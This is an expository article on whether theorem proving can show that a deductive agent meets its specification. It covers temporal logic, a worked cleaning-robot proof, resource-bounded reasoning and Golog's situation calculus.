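# Verifying deductive agents: can theorem proving show that an agent meets its specification?

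## Deductive agents, specifications and what it means to verify them

A deductive agent is a program that stores logical formulas and selects its actions by inference from them. In the lecture slides *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, Michael Wooldridge describes the usual design, in which the agent keeps a database Δ of formulas about the current state of the world and a set of rules ρ about which action suits which situation. The agent performs an action α when it can prove the formula Do(α) from Δ using the rules ρ, written Δ ⊢ρ Do(α). For example, a cleaning robot sucks up dirt once it derives Do(suck).

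Such an agent looks like a good candidate for formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a program behaves as its designers intended, because its program already consists of formulas. One can hope to write a specification, a further formula that states which behaviours are acceptable, and then prove that the agent never departs from it. Such a proof would also cover situations that no tester had thought of.

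### Early history

The idea of an agent that acts by proving theorems goes back to *Programs with Common Sense*, which John McCarthy (1958) presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In it he proposed a program called the advice taker. Earlier programs, such as Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theory Machine, also manipulated logical formulas, but their subject matter was logic itself. McCarthy wanted the advice taker to keep its knowledge of the world in logical form and deduce from it what to do. He later described the paper, published in 1959, as probably the first on logical AI.

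McCarthy's example is a man who sits at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(car, home) and want(at(I, airport)), and rules about where one can walk and where one can drive. The last premise connects wants with actions: if doing y and then z would bring about w, and the man wants w, then do(y). The advice taker was to deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)) from these premises, and deducing that sentence would start the action. McCarthy had not yet programmed any of this.

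A decade later Cordell Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, reported a working system at the Stanford Research Institute. His program QA3 used resolution, a proof method that adds the negation of a conjecture to the axioms and searches for a contradiction. Green gave every fact about the world an extra argument that names a state, and treated actions as functions from states to states. Suppose that an object is at b in state s₁, and that two axioms describe what happens when a robot pushes it from b to c and from c to d. The user asks whether a state exists in which the object is at d. QA3 proves that one does, and the proof constructs it:

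s = push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁))

This term is a plan when read from the inside outwards. Green's group used QA3 to solve problems for a wheeled robot with a camera and bumpers. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, complained that the prover had to re-establish every unchanged fact after each action, and that its efficiency depended heavily on how the user had encoded the problem.

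### Agents, environments and runs

Judging whether an agent behaves acceptably requires a definition of behaviour. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) gives one that suits any kind of agent. An environment is a tuple ⟨E, e₀, Ac, τ⟩, where E is a finite set of states, e₀ is the starting state, Ac is a finite set of actions, and τ is a function that returns the set of possible next states, given the history up to and including the latest action. That set can have several members because the agent only partly controls its environment. It can also depend on the whole history, so an action may work once and never again.

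An agent is a function Ag that takes a history ending in a state and returns an action. A run is then a sequence

e₀ · α₀ · e₁ · α₁ · e₂ · …

in which each action αₖ is the one that Ag returns for the history up to eₖ, and each new state is one that τ allows. R(Ag, Env) denotes the set of all runs of the agent Ag in the environment Env. With φ for the specification, the verification question is:

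*Does every run in R(Ag, Env) satisfy φ?*

Whether an agent meets its specification always depends on the environment model, the formal description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. For example, a server has two clients, a and b, and either may make a request at any moment. The server can give to a, give to b, or wait. It gives to a whenever a is asking, and otherwise to b if b has an unanswered request. If τ allows a to ask at every moment, there is a run in which b asks once and waits forever, and this single run is enough to refute the specification "every request gets an answer". If the environment is changed so that a never asks at two successive moments, the same agent satisfies the specification.

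Laurence and colleagues study a related problem. Given an environment and a task, they ask whether any agent can accomplish the task on all its runs. Their tasks include achievement, in which every run must reach some goal state, and maintenance, in which no run may enter a bad state. A specification is realizable if some agent can satisfy it whatever its environment does.

### Linear temporal logic

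An agent's specification has to describe behaviour over time, because the agent is supposed to keep running and has no final output to inspect. Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Its models are infinite sequences of moments, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, with a list of the basic propositions that are true at each moment. A run gives such a sequence if moment i stands for the state eᵢ together with the action that led to it. If the run stops, a common convention is to repeat its last moment forever. The run satisfies a formula φ if φ holds at moment 0.

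*METATEM* (Fisher 2006), a survey of a programming language that runs temporal formulas directly, gives the truth conditions of the future operators. The two past operators at the bottom of the table work the same way, but for earlier times.

| Formula | Reading | Holds at moment i if |
|---|---|---|
| ○A | next A | A holds at i + 1 |
| □A | always A | A holds at every j ≥ i |
| ◇A | eventually A | A holds at some j ≥ i |
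| A U B | A until B | B holds at some k ≥ i, and A holds at every j with i ≤ j < k |
| A W B | A unless B | A U B holds, or □A holds |
| ●A | previously A | i > 0 and A holds at i − 1 |
| A S B | A since B | B holds at some k ≤ i, and A holds at every j with k < j ≤ i |

"Always" and "eventually" include the present moment. Conventions for the past operators vary slightly. Some authors define "since" over only the moments strictly before i, and some count "previously A" as true at moment 0. The past operators add nothing to what formulas can express about a run as a whole, as Fisher notes, but they often make a formula shorter and easier to read.

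For the server, two requirements come to mind at once:

- □(ask(x) → ◇give(x)): whenever client x asks, x eventually receives.
- □((give(x) ∧ give(y)) → x = y): the server never gives to two different clients at the same moment.

The first is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. The second is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. When a run violates a safety property, it does so at a specific moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A violation of a liveness property has no such moment, because however long client x has waited, the answer may still come. Watching a system for a finite time can therefore refute a safety property but never a pure liveness property. Adding a deadline turns the liveness requirement into a safety property, as in "Client x receives within ten moments", even though it still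 requires something good to happen.

We can use "since" to state a third requirement, that the server gives only to clients with an outstanding request: □(give(x) → ●(¬give(x) S ask(x))). This means that if x receives now, then x asked at some earlier moment and has received nothing in between.

The choice of temporal operator can determine whether an agent can meet its specification alone or depends on its environment. Fisher's example is request → (reply U acknowledgement), for a system that keeps replying until it gets an acknowledgement. "Until" (U) requires the acknowledgement to arrive, which the system cannot control. If "unless" replaces it, the system only has to keep replying for as long as no acknowledgement comes, which it can do alone.

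A similar problem arises with the server if a designer replaces "eventually" with "next" and demands □(ask(x) → ○give(x)) as well as one gift at a time. This specification is consistent because some runs satisfy both demands, namely those in which two clients never ask at once. But if the clients are free to ask together, no agent can satisfy both demands, so the specification is not realizable.

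### Proof, decidability and model checking

A proof is a finite list of formulas ending in the theorem. Each formula is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a fixed rule of inference to earlier formulas, so a machine can check the proof line by line. For example, suppose one client has the server to itself and the server's program guarantees □(ask(a) → ○give(a)). Temporal logic has the theorem ○A → ◇A, because the next moment is one of the future moments. Combining the two gives □(ask(a) → ◇give(a)), the liveness property from above.

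Proving a safety property usually requires induction. One shows that A holds at the start and that whenever A holds at one moment it also holds at the next, and concludes □A. The hard part is finding a suitable A. Assuming only that the desired property holds at one moment is often not enough to prove that it holds at the next, so one must first strengthen the property.

Three technical terms describe how far one can rely on proof. A proof system is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises, meaning what is true in every model where the premises are true. It is complete if it proves everything that follows. A logic is decidable if some algorithm can determine in finitely many steps whether any given formula is valid, meaning true in every model.

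Propositional logic, which has no variables for objects, and first-order logic, which can express statements about "all clients" or "some client", both have sound and complete proof systems, but only propositional logic is decidable. In first-order logic, a systematic search will find a proof if one exists but may run forever if none does, and there is no general way to tell which case applies while the search is running. Green's program could therefore return "no proof found", as well as yes or no, when a search ran out of time or space.

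Adding time to the logic makes theorem proving harder. Propositional temporal logic is still decidable, but Fisher gives its complexity as PSPACE-complete, which means the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Full first-order temporal logic has no mechanical proof system that is both sound and complete, because no procedure can list all the valid formulas.

If a logic is undecidable, no method succeeds on every formula, but a method may still succeed on the particular formula at hand. Wooldridge and Ciancarini therefore go too far in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* when they conclude from undecidability that sufficiently rich logical languages cannot be executed at all. For METATEM, Fisher accepts the full language and treats execution as an attempt that may fail. Verification in undecidable logics is possible in the same way, and people do prove theorems in them,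 though often with a good deal of human help.

Verification by theorem proving derives the specification from axioms that describe the agent and its environment. Model checking instead builds a model M of all the program's possible computations and searches it exhaustively to determine whether the specification holds. For CTL, a temporal logic that can express claims about alternative futures, Wooldridge and Ciancarini give a running time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states in M, which they regard as the main advantage over proof. A model checker can also usually print a run that violates the specification, whereas a failed search for a proof may mean only that the prover stopped before finding one. However, M ordinarily has to be finite and small enough to search, while a proof can cover infinitely many states.

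### Specifying, running and verifying

Wooldridge and Ciancarini distinguish three uses of formal methods in software engineering: specifying systems, programming them directly, and verifying them. People confuse these uses because the same formula can serve all three. As a specification, □(ask(x) → ◇give(x)) is a standard for judging any server, whatever language it is written in. METATEM can take the formula as a program, which its interpreter tries to make true as it runs. In verification, the formula is a conjecture about an existing server, and someone has to prove it or find a run that violates it.

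Green had separated much the same jobs for ordinary programs. Let the specification R(x, y) mean that the list y is a sorted version of the list x. When a prover finds some y such that R(a, y), for one particular list a, it acts as the sorting program itself. It can also verify a program g that somebody has written, by proving R(x, g(x)) for all x. Green also considered asking for a proof that every x has some y with R(x, y), from which the prover extracts a new program. Verification becomes difficult in the step from one list to all lists, and for programs with loops or recursion the prover needs induction axioms to make that step.

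Each job can go wrong separately. In *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, Raimondi calls the translation of requirements into formulas a key step in verification, and no later proof will reveal a mistake made there. If the clients needed an answer within a minute, a correct proof of □(ask(x) → ◇give(x)) would not show that the agent meets their requirement, because the formula only requires that an answer come eventually.

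Specifications that mention an agent's mental states raise another difficulty. Wooldridge and Ciancarini give an example from process control: if agent i believes that valve 32 is open, then i should intend that agent j believe it too. The usual semantics defines belief using sets of possible worlds, but nobody can say which sets correspond to an arbitrary program. The problem is easier for deductive agents than for most, since "the agent believes p" can mean that p is in the agent's database, or that its prover can derive p from the database.

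### The agent's proofs and proofs about the agent

In addition to the three uses of logic listed above, an agent can itself manipulate logical formulas as its representation of the world. *Formalisms for Multi-Agent Systems*, the report of a 1996 panel discussion, counts work of this kind separately. It also criticizes formal work on agents for often failing to make clear which role its logic has.

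Verifying a deductive agent may involve two provers, and it is important not to confuse what they prove. The agent's own prover establishes Δ ⊢ρ Do(α), which means that the rules ρ recommend action α given the current database Δ. The verifier's prover has to establish that the specification φ follows from a description of the whole agent and a model of its environment. The agent's proof can be correct while the agent behaves badly. If a thief has taken the car, McCarthy's traveller can still validly deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)), because at(car, home) is still among his premises.

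Green's robot is a more interesting case because each of its plans comes with a proof that the plan reaches the goal, provided that the axioms are true. Green acknowledged that the axioms were approximations. The robot had no grip on the objects it pushed and the floor was uneven, so an object might not end up where the axiom predicted. The robot was therefore to push, back up, look, and make a new plan from the object's new position. The proofs of individual plans do not show that this cycle ever gets the object to its destination, which is a liveness property of the agent. Green hoped the process would converge. He could imagine formalizing the entire cycle, including the calls to the theorem prover, but had not attempted it.

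Michael Wooldridge, in his 1992 doctoral thesis, set out to build logics for proofs of this outside kind. He began with a simple model of multi-agent systems and based logics of time and belief on their execution histories. Wooldridge and Ciancarini describe how to verify an agent with such a logic. The verifier first writes axioms for the agent programming language, then derives from the agent's program text a "program theory", a set of formulas that describe the program's behaviour, and finally tries to prove the specification from that theory. The time operators describe the agent's continuing behaviour, and the belief operator represents the formulas that the agent stores. The approach worked for two languages, AGENT0 and Concurrent MetateM, largely because both have a simple rule-based semantics. The axioms are much harder to write for more complex agents.

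Under the possible-worlds semantics for the belief operator, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, as if it had unlimited time to reason. Wooldridge and Ciancarini point out that no real agent is like that. If a deductive agent's prover stops after one second, for example, the agent may fail to derive Do(α) in time, even when Do(α) follows from its database and rules, and may do something else or nothing. A proof that assumes the agent draws every conclusion available to it therefore does not show that this time-limited agent meets its specification.

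## A cleaning robot that chooses its actions by proving theorems

The standard textbook example of a deductive agent is a robot that vacuums a small room. It is simple enough to verify by hand, but the proof depends on a surprising number of facts about the room, the sensor and the motors. The agent design comes from Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson's textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), where it is called a "deliberate agent". Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* presents the design with a cleaning task adapted from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook.

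### The database and the rules

The room is a 3-by-3 grid of squares. Square (0, 0) is the south-west corner. The first coordinate increases to the east and the second to the north. The robot starts at (0, 0), facing north. It has three actions: *forward* moves it one square ahead, *turn* rotates it 90 degrees to the right, and *suck* removes the dirt beneath it. Its sensor gives the percept *dirt* if the robot is standing on dirt, and *null* otherwise.

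The database Δ uses three predicates. In(x, y) gives the robot's position, Facing(d) its heading, and Dirt(x, y) means that square (x, y) is dirty. After each percept p, a function brings the database up to date:

next(Δ, p) = (Δ \ old(Δ)) ∪ new(Δ, p)

Here old(Δ) contains all the In, Facing and Dirt facts in Δ, and new(Δ, p) contains their replacements. Wooldridge leaves the definition of new as an exercise. The function has to calculate the robot's position from its previous position and last action, because the sensor detects only dirt. The last action is not an argument of new, so the robot must either store it in the database or derive it again from the old facts.

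Wooldridge prints five rules:

1. In(x, y) ∧ Dirt(x, y) → Do(suck)
2. In(0, 0) ∧ Facing(north) ∧ ¬Dirt(0, 0) → Do(forward)
3. In(0, 1) ∧ Facing(north) ∧ ¬Dirt(0, 1) → Do(forward)
4. In(0, 2) ∧ Facing(north) ∧ ¬Dirt(0, 2) → Do(turn)
5. In(0, 2) ∧ Facing(east) → Do(forward)

The ¬Dirt conditions keep the movement rules from applying on a dirty square, so that only one action has a proof at a time. Rule 5 lacks this condition, but this does no harm as long as no new dirt appears, because the robot turns east at (0, 2) only after cleaning that square. If dirt fell there just after the turn, both Do(suck) and Do(forward) would have proofs.

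Rules 2 to 4 also need a convention about missing facts. After a *null* percept the database contains no Dirt fact, but in classical logic the absence of Dirt(0, 0) does not prove ¬Dirt(0, 0), so rule 2 could never apply. The usual remedy is the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact missing from the database as false. This makes all squares except possibly the robot's own count as clean, which is harmless here because the rules test only the square the robot is on.

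### How the robot selects an action

The robot passes its database to a procedure with three stages:

1. Take each action a in turn and try to prove Do(a) from Δ with the rules ρ. Return the first action for which this succeeds.
2. If there is none, go through the actions again and try to prove ¬Do(a). Return the first action for which no such proof exists.
3. If every action has a proof of ¬Do(a), return null, which means that the robot does nothing.

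The first loop searches for an action that the rules prescribe. If there is none, the second loop searches for an action that the rules do not forbid. The following run starts with dirt at (0, 2) and (1, 2), as in the example in *Deductive Reasoning Agents*.

| Step | Square | Facing | Percept | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | north | null | 2 | forward |
| 1 | (0, 1) | north | null | 3 | forward |
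| 2 | (0, 2) | north | dirt | 1 | suck |
| 3 | (0, 2) | north | null | 4 | turn |
| 4 | (0, 2) | east | null | 5 | forward |
| 5 | (1, 2) | east | dirt | 1 | suck |
| 6 | (1, 2) | east | null | none | ? |

At step 6 none of the five rules applies, so the procedure goes on to the second loop. No rule concludes ¬Do(a) for any action, so every action passes the test and the robot performs the first one in its list. If that is *turn*, the robot spins in place forever, and if it is *forward*, the robot drives to (2, 2) and then into the wall. The second loop picks an arbitrary action when no rule applies, and it never returns null unless the programmer has written explicit prohibitions.

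### Searches that never end

Because full first-order logic is undecidable, even the first loop may never finish. If Do(turn) has no proof, the robot may search for one forever and never try to prove Do(forward). It could avoid this by rotating through the searches, running one step of each at a time. Then, if any Do(a) has a proof, the robot will find one.

Rotation does not help with the second loop, where the robot must show that no proof of ¬Do(a) exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will stop. First-order formulas can describe a program's execution step by step, so that a sentence Halts has a proof exactly when the program stops. Suppose the robot's database contains such a description and its rules include Halts → ¬Do(forward). Then *forward* passes the second test exactly when the program runs forever. A robot that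 could always complete this test could determine whether any program stops, which is impossible by Turing's result.

A time limit on the prover would force an answer, but the prover may stop too early. In the first loop, the robot may then miss an action that the rules prescribe. In the second, it may perform an action that the rules forbid, so a designer who cares about safety properties would do better to leave the second loop out.

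The vacuum robot avoids the problem because its rules need only a weak logic. They use three values for each coordinate, four headings and no function symbols, so only 28 facts can arise: nine each for In and Dirt, four for Facing, and three each for Do and ¬Do. The prover can apply the rules until nothing new appears, and if ¬Do(a) is not among the results, then ¬Do(a) has no proof. Weakening the logic is one of three remedies that *Deductive Reasoning Agents* lists. The others are to use symbolic representations that are not logical formulas, and to do the reasoning when designing the agent instead of while it runs. The weaker logic makes the rules less general. With function symbols, one set of rules could cover rooms of every size, but the number of possible facts would then be infinite.

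### Completing the rules

The robot needs more rules before anyone can prove that it cleans the room. Wooldridge's route goes up the first column, down the second and up the third, and ends at (2, 2). The robot can only turn right, so it needs three turns at (1, 0) to change from facing south to facing east, and three more at (2, 0) to face north. The table gives all the movement rules. Each one also requires the current square to be clean, including the rule for (0, 2) facing east.

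| Square | Facing | Action |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1) | north | forward |
| (0, 2) | north | turn |
| (0, 2) | east | forward |
| (1, 2) | east | turn |
| (1, 2), (1, 1) | south | forward |
| (1, 0) | south, west or north | turn |
| (1, 0) | east | forward |
| (2, 0) | east, south or west | turn |
| (2, 0), (2, 1) | north | forward |

This makes sixteen movement rules, one for each of the eight forward moves and eight turns of the sweep. Three more rules make the robot stop at the end by concluding ¬Do(turn), ¬Do(forward) and ¬Do(suck) when it faces north on a clean square at (2, 2).

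Wooldridge also wants the robot to return to (0, 0) and start again. Rules of the same kind cannot achieve this if the robot only turns right, although he suggests they will. The robot can enter (0, 0) only by moving west from (1, 0) or south from (0, 1). When it faces west at (1, 0), it must turn to continue the sweep. It can never face south at (0, 1), because it moves forward as soon as it faces north there, and at (0, 2) it moves forward as soon as it faces east. The robot would need to store another fact, such as Returning, so that it could act differently at the same square and heading on the way out and on the way back.

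### Proving that the room ends up clean

Let *clean* mean that no square has dirt on it. The specification is ◇□*clean*, which means that from some point on, the room stays clean. Assume that the sensor is exact, every action has its intended effect, no new dirt appears, the database is correct at the start, and the robot completes each decision before anything in the room changes.

The first thing to prove is that the database always matches the room, meaning that its In and Facing facts are true and it contains a Dirt fact exactly when the robot's square is dirty. This holds at the start. If it holds at one step, it holds at the next, because the action changes the robot's real position and heading just as the function new changes the stored ones, and the sensor reports the dirt correctly. By induction, it holds at every step.

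The robot also never leaves dirt behind. The movement rules apply only on a clean square and no new dirt appears, so any remaining dirt is on the robot's current square or further along the route.

The main proof uses induction on n, the number of dirty squares, to show that wherever the robot is on its route, if none of the dirty squares is behind it, it will eventually clean them all. For n = 0 there is nothing left to clean. Suppose the claim holds for n, and that n + 1 squares are dirty. Every square before the next dirty one is clean, so exactly one movement rule applies at each step, and the robot reaches the dirty square after at most sixteen moves. Only Rule 1 applies there, so the robot sucks up the dirt. This leaves n dirty squares, which it will also clean, by assumption. Since no new dirt appears, the room then stays clean, which proves ◇□clean.

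The argument also shows that the room is clean after at most 25 actions, because the sweep takes sixteen moves plus one *suck* for each dirty square. The argument covers all 512 possible patterns of dirt without listing them, although their number doubles with each square added to the room. The robot's own prover does not prove any of this, since it only derives one Do(a) at a time.

### What happens when an assumption fails

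Each of the assumptions is necessary, and some failures do more damage than others:

- If the sensor misses dirt, the robot drives on and never returns to the square. If the sensor keeps reporting dirt on a clean square, the robot sucks there forever and never reaches the rest of the room.
- If *suck* sometimes fails, the robot detects the dirt again and repeats the action. The room still ends up clean provided that suction always works after finitely many attempts, but the limit of 25 actions no longer holds.
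- If new dirt falls behind the robot, it stays there.
- If the robot actually starts facing east while its database contains Facing(north), it follows the same route rotated by 90 degrees and runs into the south wall on its third forward move.

An unreliable *forward* is worse than an unreliable *suck*, because no percept reveals the error. Suppose that dirt lies at (0, 2) and (1, 2), as before, and that the wheels slip on the first move. The robot is still at (0, 0), but its database now contains In(0, 1). It therefore turns east one square too early and crosses from (0, 1) to (1, 1). It later drives into the south wall at (1, 0), and if the wall merely stops it, the stored position becomes correct again. The robot finishes at (2, 2) with a true database and has visited every square except the two dirty ones.

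A robot that circulated endlessly could deal with new dirt, but it would need a different specification because the room might never be completely clean. A natural choice is □(dirty(x, y) → ◇¬dirty(x, y)), which requires every dirty square to be clean at some later time. Meeting this specification still requires some limit on new dirt, because if dirt keeps falling on the robot's own square as fast as the robot can remove it, rule 1 always applies and the robot never moves to another square.

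### The transduction problem

Much of the difficulty of building a real robot lies in producing the percept *dirt*. Wooldridge models perception as a function *see* from states of the environment to percepts. The vacuum world has 18,432 states (nine positions, four headings and 512 patterns of dirt), and *see* maps each of them to one of just two percepts. The proof assumes that someone can build a device that computes this function. *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) calls this the transduction problem, the problem of translating the real world into an accurate and adequate symbolic description in time for the description to be useful. A robot with a video camera would have to turn an array of pixels into Dirt(0, 1).

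In 1995 they considered the problem nowhere near solved. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but a system that makes any errors still violates the assumption of exact perception. A verifier could adopt a weaker premise, for example that the sensor detects dirt with probability 0.99 on each visit, with independent errors and no false alarms. With nine dirty squares, the probability that the robot cleans them all is 0.99⁹, or about 91 percent. The logical proof is still useful because it reduces a question about the whole sweep to one about the sensor, but the figure of 0.99 can only come from testing the sensor.

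### Calculative rationality

The proof also assumed that nothing changes while the robot is deciding what to do. Suppose the robot is on a clean square at time t₁ and starts searching for a proof of Do(forward). Dirt falls on the square during the search. At time t₂ the prover finishes with a valid proof from the t₁ database, and the robot moves forward, leaving the dirt behind.

Wooldridge calls an agent calculatively rational if the action it selects was optimal when it began to decide. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant (*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). No agent can achieve that in a non-trivial environment, because computation takes time. Their example of a calculatively rational agent is a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Calculative rationality requires only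 that the agent can compute the best action, however much computation that takes (*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, 2021).

How much decision time matters depends on the environment. If only the robot's actions change the room, it will be clean after 25 actions whether each decision takes a second or a year. Russell and Subramanian mention a proposal by Levesque and Brachman to restrict environments until calculative and perfect rationality coincide. A room without new dirt is such an environment. Russell and Subramanian prefer to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment.

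If dirt can fall at any time, the verifier needs an upper limit on how long a decision takes. Doing the reasoning in advance can provide one. Wooldridge and Jennings describe the situated automata of Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who compiled a logical specification into a digital circuit that handles no formulas at run time and provably responds within a fixed time. The vacuum robot's sweep involves seventeen combinations of square and heading, each with two possible percepts, so a table with 34 rows can replace the prover. The compiled robot is no longer a deductive agent, since it stores no formulas. The correctness proof still applies, because the proof requires only that the robot take the right action in each situation.

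### Counting the steps of inference

Other researchers keep the deduction and treat every inference as an event that takes time. In such logics, including step logic and some relatives of Konolige's deduction model of belief, an agent reaches each conclusion at a particular time, which may be too late. The order of the inferences therefore matters. *Modelling communicating agents in timed reasoning logics* shows how an agent's strategy for choosing which rule to apply affects what it can take into account when it has to decide.

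Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008), in *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, showed how a machine can check such limits. Each of their agents has a set of premises and a fixed number of memory cells, each holding one clause, such as A₁ ∨ ¬A₂. In each time step, an agent can read a premise into memory, combine two stored clauses by resolution, copy a clause from another agent, or do nothing. A new clause may overwrite an old one. Their logic, BMCL, has temporal operators and a belief operator, and an agent believes exactly the clauses in its memory.

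The test problem has four clauses that contradict one another: A₁ ∨ A₂, ¬A₁ ∨ A₂, A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ and ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂. The agent's goal is to derive the contradiction. The model checker Mocha found that a single agent needs three memory cells and eight steps, counting the initial empty memory as the first step. The agent reads the first two clauses and derives A₂, reads the other two and derives ¬A₂, and combines A₂ with ¬A₂. More memory does not shorten the proof. Two agents that both have all four premises can finish in six steps with two cells each if one copies a clause from the other. With two cells each and no copying, they cannot derive the contradiction. For the corresponding problem with three variables and eight clauses, a single agent needs four cells and sixteen steps, while two agents with two cells each need thirteen steps and four messages.

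More memory can also reduce the number of steps an agent needs. In another of their examples, which uses different inference rules, an agent with room for three formulas needs seventeen steps because it has to derive an intermediate result twice. With room for four, it needs fourteen. In *Model-checking memory requirements of resource-bounded reasoners*, Albore, Bertoli and colleagues (2006) had already found in experiments with single reasoners that the memory requirement can be hard to work out even for simple problems.

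These results show that a derivation within the limits exists, but the agent may not find it. The formulas that Mocha checked describe what happens on some possible run. On other runs the agents make useless inferences, or do nothing forever, since BMCL always allows an agent to do nothing. If no derivation fits into the available time and memory, no search strategy will help, so a verifier can use a negative result directly. To guarantee that an agent decides in time, the verifier must also describe the search strategy of the agent's prover.

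The difficulty of such checks depends heavily on which resources the model includes and whether it limits them. In *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*, Bulling and Farwer considered several natural settings and found verification usually undecidable unless the setting is bounded or otherwise restricted. Some decidable cases still require a great deal of computation. In *On the complexity of resource-bounded logics*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues proved that model checking for one logic of agents with resources is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

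For the vacuum robot, the limit is easy to find by hand. Seventeen rules have a conclusion of the form Do(a), and the prover tests each of them at most once per decision during the sweep. If a test takes one millisecond and updating the database takes negligible time, the robot acts at most 17 milliseconds after reading its sensor. The robot cleans up dirt that lands on its square before the reading, but it can miss dirt that lands during those 17 milliseconds.

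## Golog agents: proofs about actions and an unlimited number of objects

The vacuum robot's rules mention nine squares by their coordinates, so only 28 facts can arise. Many agents have to handle objects nobody can list in advance, such as the parcels that will pass through a warehouse over the years. *Golog* (Levesque, Reiter and colleagues, 1997) presented a programming language for such agents, with a prototype interpreter in Prolog. The interpreter runs a program by proving from axioms that it has a legal execution. A verifier can use the same axioms to prove that every execution is acceptable.

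### The situation calculus

Golog's axioms belong to the situation calculus, a logical language for describing change that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out in 1969. The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, and do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. For example, taking photo q with a phone and then deleting photo r leads to

do(deletePhoto(r), do(takePhoto(q), S₀))

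Like Green's plans, this term is read from the inside out. A situation is a history of actions, not a state of the world. Someone who takes a photo and immediately deletes it has the same photos as before but is in a different situation.

Predicates whose truth can vary between situations are known as fluents, and they take a situation as their last argument. The phone is an example from De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, who write PhotoStored(p, s) when photo p is in the phone's memory in situation s. Each type of action has a precondition axiom, which defines when the action is possible:

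- Poss(takePhoto(p), s) ≡ true
- Poss(deletePhoto(p), s) ≡ PhotoStored(p, s)

A situation is executable if every action in its history was possible at the time.

### The frame problem

The axioms also have to describe what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. An axiom stating that photo p is in memory after takePhoto(p) implies nothing about the other photos or the phone's list of contacts. With only axioms like this, the programmer would have to add others stating that taking a photo leaves all contacts as they were, that deleting one photo leaves the others in memory, and so on. With 20 types of action and 10 fluents, there are 200 pairs of action and fluent, and most would need such an additional axiom. The difficulty of describing everything that an action does not change is called the frame problem.

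Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, proposed a single successor state axiom for each fluent. For the photos it is

PhotoStored(p, do(a, s)) ≡ a = takePhoto(p) ∨ (PhotoStored(p, s) ∧ a ≠ deletePhoto(p))

Photo p is in memory after an action if the action was taking p, or if p was already there and the action was not deleting p. Ten fluents now need only ten such axioms. However, the "≡" is correct only if the axiom lists every way the fluent can change. If a factory reset also erases photos, the axiom is false and proofs that use it are unreliable. Reiter's full title describes the solution as simple "(Sometimes)", and the basic form requires actions with definite outcomes and no indirect effects.

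### Regression

Successor state axioms make it possible to reduce a question about a later situation to a question about S₀. This procedure is called regression. Suppose we want to know whether photo p is in memory after the two actions above:

PhotoStored(p, do(deletePhoto(r), do(takePhoto(q), S₀)))

The last action was deletePhoto(r), so we put it in place of a in the successor state axiom:

deletePhoto(r) = takePhoto(p) ∨ (PhotoStored(p, do(takePhoto(q), S₀)) ∧ deletePhoto(r) ≠ deletePhoto(p))

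Deleting is never the same action as taking, so the part before "∨" is false. Two deletions are the same action only if they delete the same photo. This leaves

PhotoStored(p, do(takePhoto(q), S₀)) ∧ p ≠ r

Applying the axiom again, this time to takePhoto(q), gives

(p = q ∨ PhotoStored(p, S₀)) ∧ p ≠ r

Photo p is therefore in memory at the end exactly if it is not r and is either the new photo or one that was there from the start. The same method shows that the deletion is possible exactly if r = q ∨ PhotoStored(r, S₀). The calculation involves only three photos, so it would be the same for a phone with ten million others.

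Regression takes one round of substitution per action. Even if the last thousand actions didn't affect a photo, proving a fact about it still takes a thousand rounds, which is much the same waste that Raphael complained about in Green's system. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes two frame problems. Successor state axioms solve the representational problem by keeping the description short, but they don't solve the inferential problem, which is to avoid doing work for facts that haven't changed. Regression also needs a definite list of actions, so proofs about programs with loops still generally require induction.

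### Running and verifying a Golog program

A Golog program describes roughly what the agent should do and may leave some choices open. Its meaning is a formula Do(δ, s, s′), which holds if program δ, started in situation s, can legally end in situation s′. This Do is unrelated to the vacuum robot's Do(α).

| Program | Reading | Do(program, s, s′) holds if |
|---|---|---|
| a | perform action a | Poss(a, s) and s′ = do(a, s) |
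| φ? | test φ | φ is true in s, and s′ = s |
| δ₁; δ₂ | δ₁, then δ₂ | δ₁ can lead from s to some s″, and δ₂ from s″ to s′ |
| δ₁ ∣ δ₂ | either δ₁ or δ₂ | at least one of them can lead from s to s′ |
| πx.δ | choose some x and do δ | δ can lead from s to s′ for some x |
| δ* | repeat δ zero or more times | finitely many executions of δ can lead from s to s′ |

Take the program (πp.deletePhoto(p)); takePhoto(q), which makes room by deleting some photo and then takes a new one. The interpreter tries to prove that there is a situation s with Do(δ, S₀, s). According to the table, this requires a photo p with PhotoStored(p, S₀). If photo c is in memory at the start, the proof yields

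s = do(takePhoto(q), do(deletePhoto(c), S₀))

and the agent performs these two actions. Green's QA3 extracted plans from proofs in the same way, but QA3 had to search through all possible sequences of actions, while a Golog program restricts the search to its own executions.

Running and verifying the program are therefore closely related problems:

- Running: prove ∃s Do(δ, S₀, s).
- Verifying: prove ∀s (Do(δ, S₀, s) → φ(s)).

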